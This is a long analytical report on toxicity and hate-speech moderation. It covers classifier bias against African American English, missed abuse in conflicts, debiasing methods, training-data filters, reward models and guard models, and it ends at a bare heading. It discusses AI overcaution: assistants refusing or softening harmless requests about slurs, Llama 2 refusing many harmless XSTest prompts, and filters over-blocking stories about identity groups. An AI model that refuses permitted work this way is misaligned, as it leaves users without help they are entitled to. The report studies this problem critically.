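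The audit found that the services often reacted to group names such as "black". They over-flagged harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, as well as reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech. They also missed much implied hate, particularly against LGBTQ+ and disabled people. One hateful ToxiGen sentence ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, without naming any race. A system that depends on group names may miss that sentence and flag a harmless one about Black history.

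A lower threshold would have caught many of the hateful texts that Perspective missed. At the threshold used, it missed 75.4 per cent of ToxiGen's hateful texts and flagged only 1.2 per cent of the harmless ones. Yet when given a random hateful text and a random harmless one, it scored the hateful one higher about 83 per cent of the time. The services have probably changed since 2024, so the figures help a buyer more in deciding what to test than in choosing a service.

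### Myanmar and northern Ethiopia

Abuse that moderation misses may do the most harm during conflicts, in languages where a platform has few staff. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar described one case in its detailed findings of September 2018. A Facebook post called a human rights defender a traitor for supposedly helping the mission, and commenters called for his death. The mission reported the post four times, and Facebook replied each time that the post did not break its rules. Facebook removed it weeks later, after the mission went through a personal contact at the company.

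This is direct evidence of a failure to recognise abuse even after people had pointed it out. It does not show how much Facebook contributed to the killing and expulsion of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The mission held Myanmar's military chiefly responsible for those crimes. It called Facebook's response slow and ineffective, but said the extent to which posts had led to violence still needed independent examination.

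Amnesty International's 2023 report on Meta and the war in northern Ethiopia, *A Death Sentence for My Father*, describes the killing of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, in November 2021. Facebook posts had identified him and made accusations against him. His son reported posts to Meta and says it failed to remove them in time. The case is evidence of how Meta responded to reports, but it doesn't show whether a classifier had examined the posts or how it scored them. Amnesty also argues that Meta's ranking algorithms spread hatred by favouring posts that provoke reactions. Better detection would not resolve that complaint, and the war had political causes that neither detection nor ranking explains.

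### Why counting user reports is not enough

Meta now relies more on users to report abuse that its software misses. It told the Oversight Board that since January 2025 it has generally removed hateful posts in response to reports from users and Trusted Partners, rather than on automated detection alone. In countries in crisis, it may still remove posts without waiting for a report.

The number of reports depends on who sees a post, whether they understand it and whether they think reporting is worthwhile. A coded insult shared among people who enjoy it may get no reports. In August 2018, Facebook said that people in Myanmar reported little harmful content in Burmese, partly because of problems with its reporting tools and the display of Burmese fonts, so the low number of reports did not mean that there was little abuse. People also stop reporting when nothing happens. Some Trusted Partners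 told Internews that they had waited months for a reply, which gave them good reason to stop.

Large numbers of reports can mislead too, because people report posts they merely dislike. And a report achieves little if no competent person reads it, which is what happened when 62 people reported the Irish comment.

Platforms sometimes publish the share of removed hate speech that their software found before anyone reported it. Facebook said this share in Myanmar had risen from 13 per cent in late 2017 to about 52 per cent in the second quarter of 2018. That was probably an improvement, but the figure counts only posts that Facebook removed. If software finds 52 posts and users report 48, the share is 52 per cent whether the platform missed another 10 posts or 10,000.

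### Searching for missed harm

To estimate how much abuse a system misses, a platform has to look at posts the system didn't flag. Suppose a market has a million posts in a month. The system flags 20,000, and reviewers find that 15,000 of them are harmful. Speakers of the language then read a random sample of 2,000 of the other 980,000 posts and find 10 harmful ones, or 0.5 per cent. That suggests the system missed about 4,900 harmful posts, a miss rate of 4,900 ÷ (4,900 + 15,000), or about 25 per cent.

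Because the estimate rests on only ten posts, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 38 per cent. Reading more posts would narrow the range. The platform could also narrow it with less reading by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as in replies to members of a targeted group, posts that mix languages and posts whose language the software couldn't identify. It must then weight the results so that a category sampled ten times as heavily doesn't count ten times as much. Sampling only posts that scored just below the threshold would not be enough, because a post containing an unfamiliar slur or code word may score close to zero.

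Speakers can also supply words that are missing from the samples. The platform should pay people from targeted groups, in different regions and of different ages, to describe the insults they encounter and provide example posts. AfriHate's anonymous form is a useful model because some people will not want to repeat such words in front of a researcher. The speakers should also collect harmless uses of every new term. Otherwise, a system that has been missing "aboki" as an insult in southern Nigeria will start flagging harmless uses of it in the north.

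New terms deserve the most attention around elections, conflicts and big matches. "Tugeges" spread during an election campaign, and the Brazilian video drew on years of monkey taunts against Black footballers. A platform can watch for words, emoji and spellings that suddenly appear more often near the name of a group, party or player than in an ordinary month. A language model can help sort the candidates if given several real posts for each, but a local speaker should confirm what the term means. The platform should then search earlier posts for the same use, because the first examples will have appeared before anyone was looking for them.

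## Retraining classifiers and language models without penalising dialect

After finding which harmless posts a system flags and which harmful ones it misses, a builder usually retrains it. Retraining can easily reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. A classifier that flags nothing never penalises AAE, so a lower false-positive rate is an improvement only if the miss rate doesn't rise much, and researchers often don't report the miss rate.

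Most of the classifier experiments date from 2020 and 2021 and used models far weaker than today's. Their methods still apply to any system that learns from labelled examples, and language models can learn similar mistakes at several stages of training.

### Penalising reliance on group names

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), Kennedy, Jin and colleagues at the University of Southern California tried to stop classifiers from treating a group's name alone as a sign of hate. They trained classifiers on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. One classifier, based on the language model BERT, flagged a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred among Africans.

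The team listed 25 group names, including "Muslim" and "homosexual", and compared two remedies. The first deleted the names from all the text. The second kept them but added a penalty to the error that training tries to minimise:

total error = classification error + α × sum of (importance of each group name)²

The method measures a name's importance by hiding the name and recording how much the classifier's hate score changes, averaged over versions of the text with other plausible neighbouring words. The penalty therefore applies to the effect a name has regardless of context, and the classifier can still learn that a name next to an insult is hateful. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

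The researchers tested the classifiers on unseen Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the names. They assumed the articles were free of hate speech. We estimated the last column from the published precision and recall.

| Training | News articles flagged | Hateful Gab posts missed | Harmless Gab posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.2% | 33.2% | about 9% |
| Names deleted | 10.2% | 39.9% | about 9% |
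| Mild penalty (α = 0.1) | 16.8% | 31.0% | about 9% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 9.9% | 30.6% | about 12% |

Deleting the names more than halved the false alarms on news articles, but the classifier missed more hate because deletion removed information about whom a post attacked. The mild penalty reduced false alarms on news without increasing false alarms or missed hate on Gab. With the strong penalty, the classifier did as well on news as it did with deletion and did not miss more hate, but it seems to have flagged more harmless Gab posts.

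The penalty also changed how words ranked by their effect on the hate score. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places, while "poisoned" and "rotting" each rose by more than 350. But "stayed" rose by 5,606, so some of the associations the classifier learned instead were probably accidental.

### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

A list of names cannot capture a dialect, which also differs in spelling and grammar. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to stop a classifier from using any sign of African American English (AAE). In their model, an encoder turns each tweet into numbers, a classifier uses them to predict whether the tweet is toxic, and an "adversary" uses the same numbers to predict whether it is in AAE.

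The encoder and classifier first train in the usual way. Training then alternates between two steps. In one, the adversary learns to recognise AAE. In the other, the encoder and classifier try to minimise a two-part objective:

α × (error in predicting toxicity) + (1 − α) × (penalty if the adversary's guess differs from 0.5)

A prediction of 0.5 means that the adversary cannot distinguish the dialects. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, so hiding the dialect had 19 times the weight of detecting toxicity.

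On the 2018 set of labelled tweets, the false-positive rate for abuse in AAE fell from 20.9 to 17.7 per cent, while accuracy on all tweets fell from 81.2 to 80.3 per cent. Xia and colleagues did not report how much abuse in AAE the new model missed, so some of the improvement may have come from flagging fewer AAE tweets, whether or not they were abusive.

On the 2017 set, the false-positive rate for AAE rose from 38.3 to 42.6 per cent. This measurement is unreliable because annotators had labelled 97 per cent of the AAE tweets in the test data as toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones. Such lopsided labels also make the task nearly contradictory, because a model can't predict them well without revealing the dialect.

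Even on better data, the method removed only part of the dialect signal. The adversary's accuracy fell by at most 10 percentage points, and when training continued past that point, the classifier's accuracy dropped sharply too.

### Filtering the examples or correcting their labels

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* compared several ways of removing bias from a classifier trained on the 2018 tweets. One method trains the classifier alongside a second model whose only input is a tweet's estimated dialect. The second model accounts for whatever dialect can predict, which encourages the main classifier to learn from other features. The builder discards the second model after training.

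Other methods keep only a third of the training examples. One selects the tweets that are hardest for a trial classifier to label, on the theory that easy tweets lead classifiers to learn shortcuts, such as treating every swear word as abuse.

The researchers also tried changing the labels. They had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, rewrite AAE tweets in standard English. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version as non-toxic, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets that had been labelled toxic. In one of them, the writer told a friend not to be mad "if I forget about yo ass".

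The last two columns of the table come from a separate set of tweets by people who had stated their race. Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity.

| Training | False-positive rate, AAE | F1, all tweets | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 0.923 | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| With a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 0.923 | 12.6% | 7.5% |
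| Random third | 16.7% | 0.922 | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 0.926 | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Easiest third | 19.5% | 0.919 | 16.3% | 8.5% |
| Relabelled tweets | 12.7% | 0.916 | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Training with the dialect-only model barely helped. Developers designed such methods for tasks with one correct answer, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The premise of these methods is that the labels are right and the model has found a shortcut for predicting them. Many of these tweets had wrong labels, so a model that stopped relying on dialect would still have learned from the annotators' mistakes.

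Training on the hardest third of the examples reduced false positives in AAE without lowering F1, but the gap between Black and white authors hardly changed. Relabelling reduced it from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points. In the same study, researchers tried to stop a classifier from relying on swear words. False positives among tweets containing them fell from 64.7 to 43.7 per cent, but accuracy on all tweets fell from 94.2 to 89.7 per cent.

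The small drop in F1 after relabelling is hard to interpret because the test labels contain the same kind of mistakes as the training labels. Relabelling also introduces errors. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84 per cent of them on average. If that rate held for all the changed labels, about 150 changes were wrong, and some real abuse may now be labelled harmless. GPT-3 could also have removed an insult while rewriting a tweet.

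The researchers advise against using GPT-3 this way in practice and recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts instead. A builder who has paid speakers to label test posts can also ask them to correct training examples, starting with the AAE posts that annotators called toxic.

### Adding a second classifier for AAE

*Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) keeps the general classifier and adds one specialised for AAE. When the general classifier flags a tweet, a dialect program estimates whether the tweet is in AAE. If so, the AAE classifier makes the final decision. It was trained first on a large collection of unlabelled AAE tweets and then on the labelled ones.

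The specialist receives only tweets that the general classifier has flagged, so it can remove a flag but never add one. For any given general classifier, adding the specialist can only lower the false-positive rate for AAE and raise the miss rate, or leave either unchanged. The important choice is how much missed harm the builder accepts for each false alarm avoided.

| Labels in the test | AAE false-positive rate, before and after | AAE miss rate, before and after |
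|---|---|---|
| 2018 tweets, abusive or hateful | 22.9% → 18.3% | 0.1% → 1.6% |
| Four datasets, any toxic label | 30.0% → 27.7% | 0.8% → 1.6% |
| Three datasets, hate only | 3.5% → 0.8% | 52.4% → 79.5% |

The 2018 test data had only about 17 harmless AAE tweets, so the improvement there amounts to less than one tweet per run, although the trade-off in the first two rows looks favourable. In detecting hate, the ensemble avoided a few false alarms but missed four-fifths of the hateful AAE tweets.

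Halevy and colleagues argue that a higher miss rate can be a good sign if annotators wrongly labelled the missed tweets toxic. They examined the 17 AAE tweets that the ensemble got wrong in one run. It had passed ten that annotators called toxic. The researchers considered five of those harmless, but three others were real abuse, including one that used slurs against Haitians and told them to kill themselves. The general classifier had flagged that tweet, but the dialect program misclassified it as AAE and the specialist classifier passed it.

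The same study tested other remedies on AAE. A simplified version of the group-name penalty lowered the false-positive rate on the 2018 tweets from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent, but raised it on the four combined datasets from 30.0 to 39.2 per cent. Another method, MinDiff, penalises a classifier for giving the two dialects different scores. It cut the false-positive rate on the 2018 tweets to 8.2 per cent, but the classifier missed 52.6 per cent of the toxic AAE tweets on average. Results varied so much between runs that the classifier probably flagged almost nothing in about half of them.

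### What filters remove from a language model's training text

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, after filtering out pages they consider offensive or badly written. C4, a collection released by Google researchers, excluded every page containing any word on a blocklist. The list came from a project to keep rude words out of search suggestions and included "sex" and the reclaimed form of the n-word.

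In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared the collection with and without this filter. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of the pages that a dialect program classified as AAE and 32 per cent of those resembling Hispanic Americans' English, but only 6.2 per cent of pages in white-aligned English. It was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity.

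The filter removed much of the material it was meant to catch along with much that it was not. In a sample of 100,000 excluded pages, about 31 per cent belonged to groups of largely sexual pages, while other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Among 50 excluded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22 and 36 per cent respectively were neither offensive nor sexual, and some of these discussed same-sex marriage. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists to clean web text.

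Many developers now filter pages with models that score each one for language, toxicity or quality. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 such filters on web pages in AAE and white-aligned English, and 13 gave the AAE pages lower scores on average. They also measured how much AAE remained in 12 open collections of training text. It made up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of documents in all but one collection, which was restricted to educational material.

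These figures depend on the same kind of dialect-identification program as the 2019 studies of classifiers, and it works poorly on web pages. Deas and colleagues asked three AAE speakers to check texts from C4. Only 23 per cent of the texts that the program rated at least 90 per cent likely to be AAE had recognisable features of it. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Some of the filters may therefore have correctly rejected "AAE" pages that were spam, and the blocklist's 42 per cent is uncertain for the same reason. The AAE pages in the filter test were also about a third shorter than the others, which could affect quality scores.

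Removing the filters would not give a language model a fair picture of AAE either. Even in the filtered version of C4, about 12 per cent of the documents classified as AAE overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. The speakers thought 51 per cent of the texts with AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect to sell things. Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of ordinary AAE conversation than tweets or lyrics, but the web contains few such transcripts. A developer who wants natural AAE will have to look for it and ask speakers' permission to use it.

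### How detoxification affects AAE

Language models trained on web text sometimes produce abuse, and developers have tried several methods to "detoxify" them. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four of these methods to GPT-2, a 2019 model. One continues training on text labelled non-toxic, and two steer word choice away from toxicity. The fourth generates ten replies and keeps the one that a toxicity classifier scores lowest.

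They measured the damage with perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

The gap for AAE was much larger. Xu and colleagues compared AAE tweets with versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, so differences in topic cannot explain it. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE versions. The ratio rose to nearly 400 as the researchers strengthened the other steering method. At its default strength, this method made perplexity almost infinite, so the researchers used a hundredth of that strength when they compared the methods.

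The team also asked crowd workers to compare the detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-tweets with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but for AAE prompts, the workers more often thought the detoxified model had changed the subject or written worse.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels that all four methods learned from. People had marked comments as toxic or not, and such labels often penalise AAE and the names of minorities. Developers have moved on from GPT-2 and these methods, but the same problem can arise whenever a toxicity classifier helps to train a language model, because the model learns to avoid whatever the classifier marks as toxic.

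### Reward models

After initial training, developers often adjust a language model to produce replies that a reward model scores highly. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models and found that they were 1 to 7 percentage points less accurate in AAE, a statistically significant loss for 12 of them.

The researchers started with 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply, and used software to convert the prompts and replies into AAE. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. In standard English, a reward model correctly scored a refusal above a reply that gave the number. When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the reply with the PIN higher. Training on such scores could make an assistant less careful with AAE speakers, as well as less helpful.

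The finding that reward models prefer standard English is less certain. All 17 models preferred it when software had produced the AAE. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six preferred standard English, nine preferred AAE and two showed no clear preference. Awkward conversion may explain part of the difference, since AAE speakers rated one of the two conversion tools only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. However, the human-written texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, which reward models do not normally score.

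All the models also scored standard English replies above AAE replies when the prompt was in AAE. This isn't necessarily a fault. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy than one that used standard English. An assistant should understand AAE whichever dialect it replies in, and developers should ask AAE speakers which they prefer for replies.

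Neither the reward-model study nor the data-filter study tested a remedy. The closest equivalent to relabelling would be to collect AAE speakers' preferences among replies to their own prompts, then check whether the reward model predicts those preferences better.

### Retraining a guard model for Taiwan

Researchers at Chunghwa Telecom Laboratories in Taiwan built the guard model described in *TWGuard* from Llama Guard 3. In the earlier audit of reclaimed slurs, adding definitions to Llama Guard 3's prompt had not helped. The researchers collected post titles from a popular bulletin board and prompts that Taiwanese users had sent to a chatbot. People labelled a selection of these, and a language model rewrote some of the safe prompts as unsafe ones, which people then checked. The final training set had 16,267 prompts, about 7 per cent of them unsafe.

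The researchers tested the model on 665 other prompts from the same collection.

| | Llama Guard 3 | TWGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe prompts flagged | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe prompts missed | 43.6% | 6.0% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.654 | 0.970 |

The last row shows how well a model ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones across all thresholds, with a maximum score of 1. Because this score rose so much, the improvement cannot come only from flagging more or fewer prompts.

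The examples show what local data contributed. About 69 per cent of the unsafe prompts that Llama Guard 3 missed used a joking question format from Taiwanese internet culture. One was the question of how many years it would take for gay people to die out now that they could marry. Another used a vulgar Taiwanese Hokkien term for sex, spelled by sound in Chinese characters. Qwen3Guard, trained on far more Mandarin, made a different mistake. In strict mode it flagged 21 safe prompts, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president.

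Local retraining needed little enough data that most communities could collect it. A version trained on 1,078 prompts, about half of them unsafe, flagged 1.7 per cent of the safe prompts and missed 2.3 per cent of the unsafe ones.

The results probably overstate how well the model would do in practice. The safe examples came from prompts that Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service had scored as low in toxicity. Friendly insults and reclaimed slurs would often have scored too high to be included, so the 0.2 per cent is weak evidence of how often the model over-flags such speech. Rewritten versions of the same prompt may also have ended up in both the training and test data.

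It is also unclear whether the model became less accurate elsewhere. The only outside test was ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts in another language. The model's F1 was 0.645, compared with a published 0.538 for Llama Guard 3. That is encouraging, but the researchers did not test Mandarin from Singapore or mainland China. They note that prompts about same-sex marriage may need different labels in Singapore and Taiwan, and that 媳婦 commonly means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often "wife" elsewhere. A platform that serves several regions should run the retrained model on each region's test set before replacing the old model everywhere.

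### Better separation or a different mix of errors

A builder can check whether retraining has helped by comparing the old and new models at the same false-positive rate. Suppose the old model flags 10 per cent of harmless AAE posts and misses 25 per cent of harmful ones, while the new one flags 5 per cent and misses 30 per cent. The builder raises the old model's threshold until it also flags 5 per cent. If it then misses 40 per cent, the new model is better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. If it misses 30 per cent, changing the threshold would have given the same result without retraining.

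Few of the studies made this comparison, so some of the judgments in the table are tentative.

| Remedy | Harmless text flagged | Harmful text missed | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting group names | Less | More | Shifts errors |
| Mild penalty on group names | Less | About the same | Better separation, but not shown for AAE |
| Hiding dialect from the classifier | Less on one dataset | Not reported for AAE | Unclear |
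| Training on hard examples | Less | Not reported for AAE | Possibly better, but the racial gap remains |
| Relabelling AAE tweets | Less | Not reported for AAE | Probably better if the new labels are right |
| AAE specialist | Less | More, especially hate | Mostly shifts errors |
| MinDiff | Less on the 2018 tweets | Much more | Shifts errors |
| Retraining on Taiwanese prompts | Less | Much less | Better separation in Taiwan |

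The more convincing improvements came from giving the model better information about what harmful and harmless text looks like. Methods that only required it to treat groups alike often achieved this by flagging less text.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, found the same danger in a method for making guard models more consistent. Guard models can give very different safety scores to sentences that mean much the same. One model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41. Pinneri and Louizos generated paraphrases of each reply and trained the models to give all of them the same score.

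The result depended on the target score. When the target was the average score, verdicts changed less often between paraphrases, but mainly because the models began to label almost everything safe, and their accuracy fell. A more cautious target stayed close to the main cluster of scores and left out a few unusually safe ones. With that target, the larger Llama Guard 3 model's accuracy on a separate benchmark rose from 72.5 to 74.5 per cent.

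A builder could try this with the matched AAE and standard English posts from the dialect test, keeping some pairs back to measure the result. Pinneri and Louizos did not test dialects, and their results for other unfamiliar styles, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, give some reason for caution. Among replies that Llama Guard 3 had confidently called safe, the share for which it changed its verdict on at least one restyled version rose from 6.5 per cent before training to 10.0 per cent after. For another guard model, Granite Guardian, the share rose from 18.9 to 26.9 per cent.

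## Deciding which words an assistant may use, quote or explain

A moderation system judges other people's words, but an assistant also has to choose its own, and it belongs to none of the groups that slurs target. Like any outsider, it can write "queer history", because the people who reclaimed "queer" offered the word to the public. It can't greet a user with the n-word, even if the user said it first as a friendly greeting.

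An assistant can refuse a harmless request, or comply with one it should refuse and produce something that demeans people. Training can push it towards either error, partly because some data filters and reward models penalise dialect.

### Five situations

| Situation | Wrong refusal | Wrong compliance |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes in dialect or with a reclaimed term | Warns the user about their language instead of answering | Repeats the slur back to the user |
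| The user asks what a slur means | Declines, or is too vague to show whom the word demeans | Gives a meaning without the contempt, so a learner starts using the word |
| The user wants a passage containing a slur translated or transcribed | Declines, or quietly replaces the slur with something milder | Adds a slur, or picks a harsher one than the original |
| The user wants dialogue for fiction | Makes a bigoted character speak politely | Writes a page of abuse because the request gave the speaker a name |
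| The assistant picks a word that is offensive in some regions | Avoids the word even where it is ordinary | Uses it for readers who will find it offensive |

People who ask what a slur means have often just read or heard it, and may need the answer to decide whether to report someone. The assistant should explain whom the word demeans, how offensive it is in different places, and whether members of the group use it among themselves. For "tugeges", it should explain both the word's use as an ethnic insult and its newer meaning, a blindly loyal voter, and mention that Kenyans disagree about the word.

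Translating a slur into a milder word can do as much harm as refusing to translate it. The English version of the Zulu tweet translated "amakwerekwere" as "foreigner", which would make it useless to a migrant trying to prove harassment.

Some very common words are vulgar only in certain countries. In Spain, "coger el autobús" means to catch the bus, but in Argentina and Mexico "coger" is a vulgar word for having sex. An assistant writing for readers in several countries can use "tomar", which is harmless in all of them, but if it refused to use "coger" for a reader in Madrid, it would sound foreign.

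### OpenAI's ban on slurs and its exceptions

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, since replaced, OpenAI (2025) prohibited hateful content "targeting protected groups", including slurs. The rule had "root" authority, the highest level, so neither users nor companies building products on the models could switch it off.

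As worded, the rule may prohibit only content that targets a group, in which case a harmless use of a slur is acceptable. But a cautious model could read it as a ban on the words themselves. The rule has no exception for reclaimed terms.

OpenAI's policy makes an exception for critical, analytical or educational contexts, provided that the reply doesn't endorse the hatred. In one example, a user asks for extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and an explanation of why it is harmful. OpenAI approved a reply that quoted an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s, labelled it as propaganda and explained how it dehumanised people. It rejected a reply that quoted the same words and added only that the slogan was common at the time. By that standard, a bare dictionary definition of a slur might not be enough either.

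Fiction is harder to place because the rule on hateful content did not mention art, although the rule on erotica and gore made an exception for artistic contexts. To be allowed, a scene in which a novelist's villain uses a slur would have to count as a "critical" context. That reading is reasonable if the scene shows what the villain is like, but it fits poorly when a user requests thirty insults and only attributes them to a character.

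A separate rule allowed models to translate, summarise or correct text the user supplied, even if they would not normally produce it. OpenAI reasoned that the user already had the text, so transforming it added little risk. This exception covered "restricted or sensitive content", which seems to include slurs, though OpenAI's examples were a question about buying cannabis and a directory of alumni. Models were not allowed to fill in missing parts, so if a user has replaced some letters of a slur with asterisks, the translation should presumably keep it masked.

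OpenAI treated swearing much more leniently. Its models were supposed to swear only in clearly appropriate contexts, but an ordinary request could provide one. When a user asked for rap lyrics about cats with a swear word in every line, OpenAI wanted the model to write them. The model could also swear if a user asked it to talk like a realistic pirate.

Even a correct refusal can be badly worded. OpenAI preferred to answer a request for racist jokes with a brief refusal and an offer of other jokes. It marked down a reply that told the user to treat everyone with kindness, calling it preachy.

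### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the document now follows five values, including harm minimisation and care, and most of the detailed style guidance is gone. Style is supposed to adapt to what people prefer. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) adds that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

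Neither report mentions a change to the ban on slurs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and found them similar in practice, with the same order of authority and absolute limits. An earlier revision, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) dates to August, mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and models' descriptions of their own abilities. The ban therefore probably remains in some form. The old rule on profanity is more likely to have been dropped, because it was part of the guidance on professional tone.

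The new version also tells models to follow relevant social and professional norms by default. Of the reported changes, this comes closest to a rule on regional differences, but it is hard to apply when a writer and their readers have different norms. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases. The older examples about propaganda and cats have the same problem. A builder would learn more from an example about a reclaimed slur in a short story.

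Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. The version published in January 2026 lets users ask for crude language. Its short list of absolute prohibitions covers dangers such as weapons of mass destruction but not slurs, so Claude relies on broader principles about harm and respect to decide when to use them. Such principles may work better than fixed rules in cases that nobody foresaw, but they make it harder for a novelist to predict which lines Claude will write.

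Models also don't always follow their developers' published rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025) found significant gaps when it tested models against their developers' rules. Anyone building a product on one of these models should test all five situations directly.

### Refusing because a word looks dangerous

The best-known test of wrong refusals is XSTest, which Paul Röttger and other researchers released in 2023. It has 250 harmless prompts, many of which contain an alarming word, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Another 200 prompts are similar but unsafe, so a model can't do well by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of the harmless prompts outright when it was run with its original system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before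 each conversation).

That result is now out of date. XSTest's prompts have been public for three years, and a developer can train a model to answer them without making it any better at judging unfamiliar ones. The prompts also deal more with violence and crime than with slurs, so a model could answer all of them correctly and still refuse to explain what "chamar" means.

A builder can apply the same design to slurs by writing pairs of requests that share a word. For example, one user asks why a neighbour's comment containing "chamar" upset a colleague, and another asks for a comment that uses the word to humiliate a colleague. The assistant should answer the first and decline the second. Speakers of each language should write the pairs, and the test should count a vague or softened answer as a failure, because it helps the user little more than a refusal would.

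### Filters that block stories about identity groups

An assistant may write an acceptable scene that the user never sees, because many products first pass the text through a separate moderation service. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such services wrongly block text about particular groups. The researchers audited Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, a version of Llama Guard, and services from Google and Anthropic. They used seven datasets, which included short online comments and longer creative writing, such as material about films and television shows. They tagged texts related to any of nine groups: women, men, Christians, non-Christians, straight people, LGBT people, white people, non-white people and disabled people.

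For services that return a yes-or-no flag, they calculated:

speech suppression for a group = false-positive rate for texts about the group ÷ false-positive rate for all texts

Suppose a service wrongly flags 4 per cent of all harmless texts and 6 per cent of those about disabled people. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 1.5, so harmless texts about disabled people are one and a half times as likely to be flagged as harmless texts in general. For services that return scores, the researchers took each harmless text's highest score in any category, such as violence or sex, and compared the median for the group with the median for all harmless texts.

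The ratio allows a comparison between a strict service and a lenient one, but a buyer also needs the underlying rates, because the ratio does not measure how often either service blocks a story. A service that wrongly flagged 0.2 per cent of texts about a group and 0.1 per cent overall would score 2, worse than the service in the example, although it blocked far fewer texts.

Proebsting and colleagues found that the services were more likely to suppress harmless text about seven of the nine groups than other harmless text, with slight variation between services. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. The seven included men and white people, so the problem was not confined to marginalised groups.

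The reasons for the flags also differed. Services tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about non-Christians as hateful or violent, and text about both LGBT and straight people as sexual. These patterns are more useful to a builder than a single ratio because they suggest what to test. For example, a self-harm filter could block an ordinary scene in a story whose main character uses a wheelchair.

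The services made fewer of these mistakes on the longer creative texts than on short comments. However, they often flagged violence that film and television audiences generally accept, including scenes from films rated suitable for most teenagers. The audit deliberately did not measure how often the services failed to flag harmful text, so a builder also needs to test filters on harmful stories before choosing one.

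### Insults that translation adds or removes

Translation software can add an offensive word with no counterpart in the original. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2023), Marta Costa-jussà and colleagues used the word lists from Meta's No Language Left Behind project to check translations of about 472,000 English sentences into 164 languages. The sentences described people by characteristics such as age, disability and sexual orientation. Depending on the language, between 0 and 5 per cent of the translations contained toxicity that was not in the English.

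Results tended to be worst in languages with little training data, and sentences about sexual orientation, gender and disability were among the most affected. Sometimes the system chose a slur where a neutral term existed, and sometimes it produced words with no basis in the source. The figures depend on word lists, which have the faults described earlier, but people who checked a sample of eight languages confirmed the problem. General assistants now do much of the translation that specialised systems did in 2023, so these rates are a reason to test assistants but can't be used to estimate their errors.

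The test should look for insults lost in translation as well as added ones. Checking the original and the translation against a word list can find candidates of both kinds, but a bilingual speaker has to decide whether the wording has become more or less insulting.

The right translation sometimes depends on its purpose. "Thanks, mate" is a fair version of Cavani's "Gracias negrito" for someone who wants to know what he meant, but it would have been no use to the commission that had to judge the word itself. A literal translation would have kept the racial reference but lost the affection. For the commission, an assistant should leave "negrito" in Spanish and explain how Uruguayans use it and how an English reader might take it.

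### Whether to answer in the user's dialect

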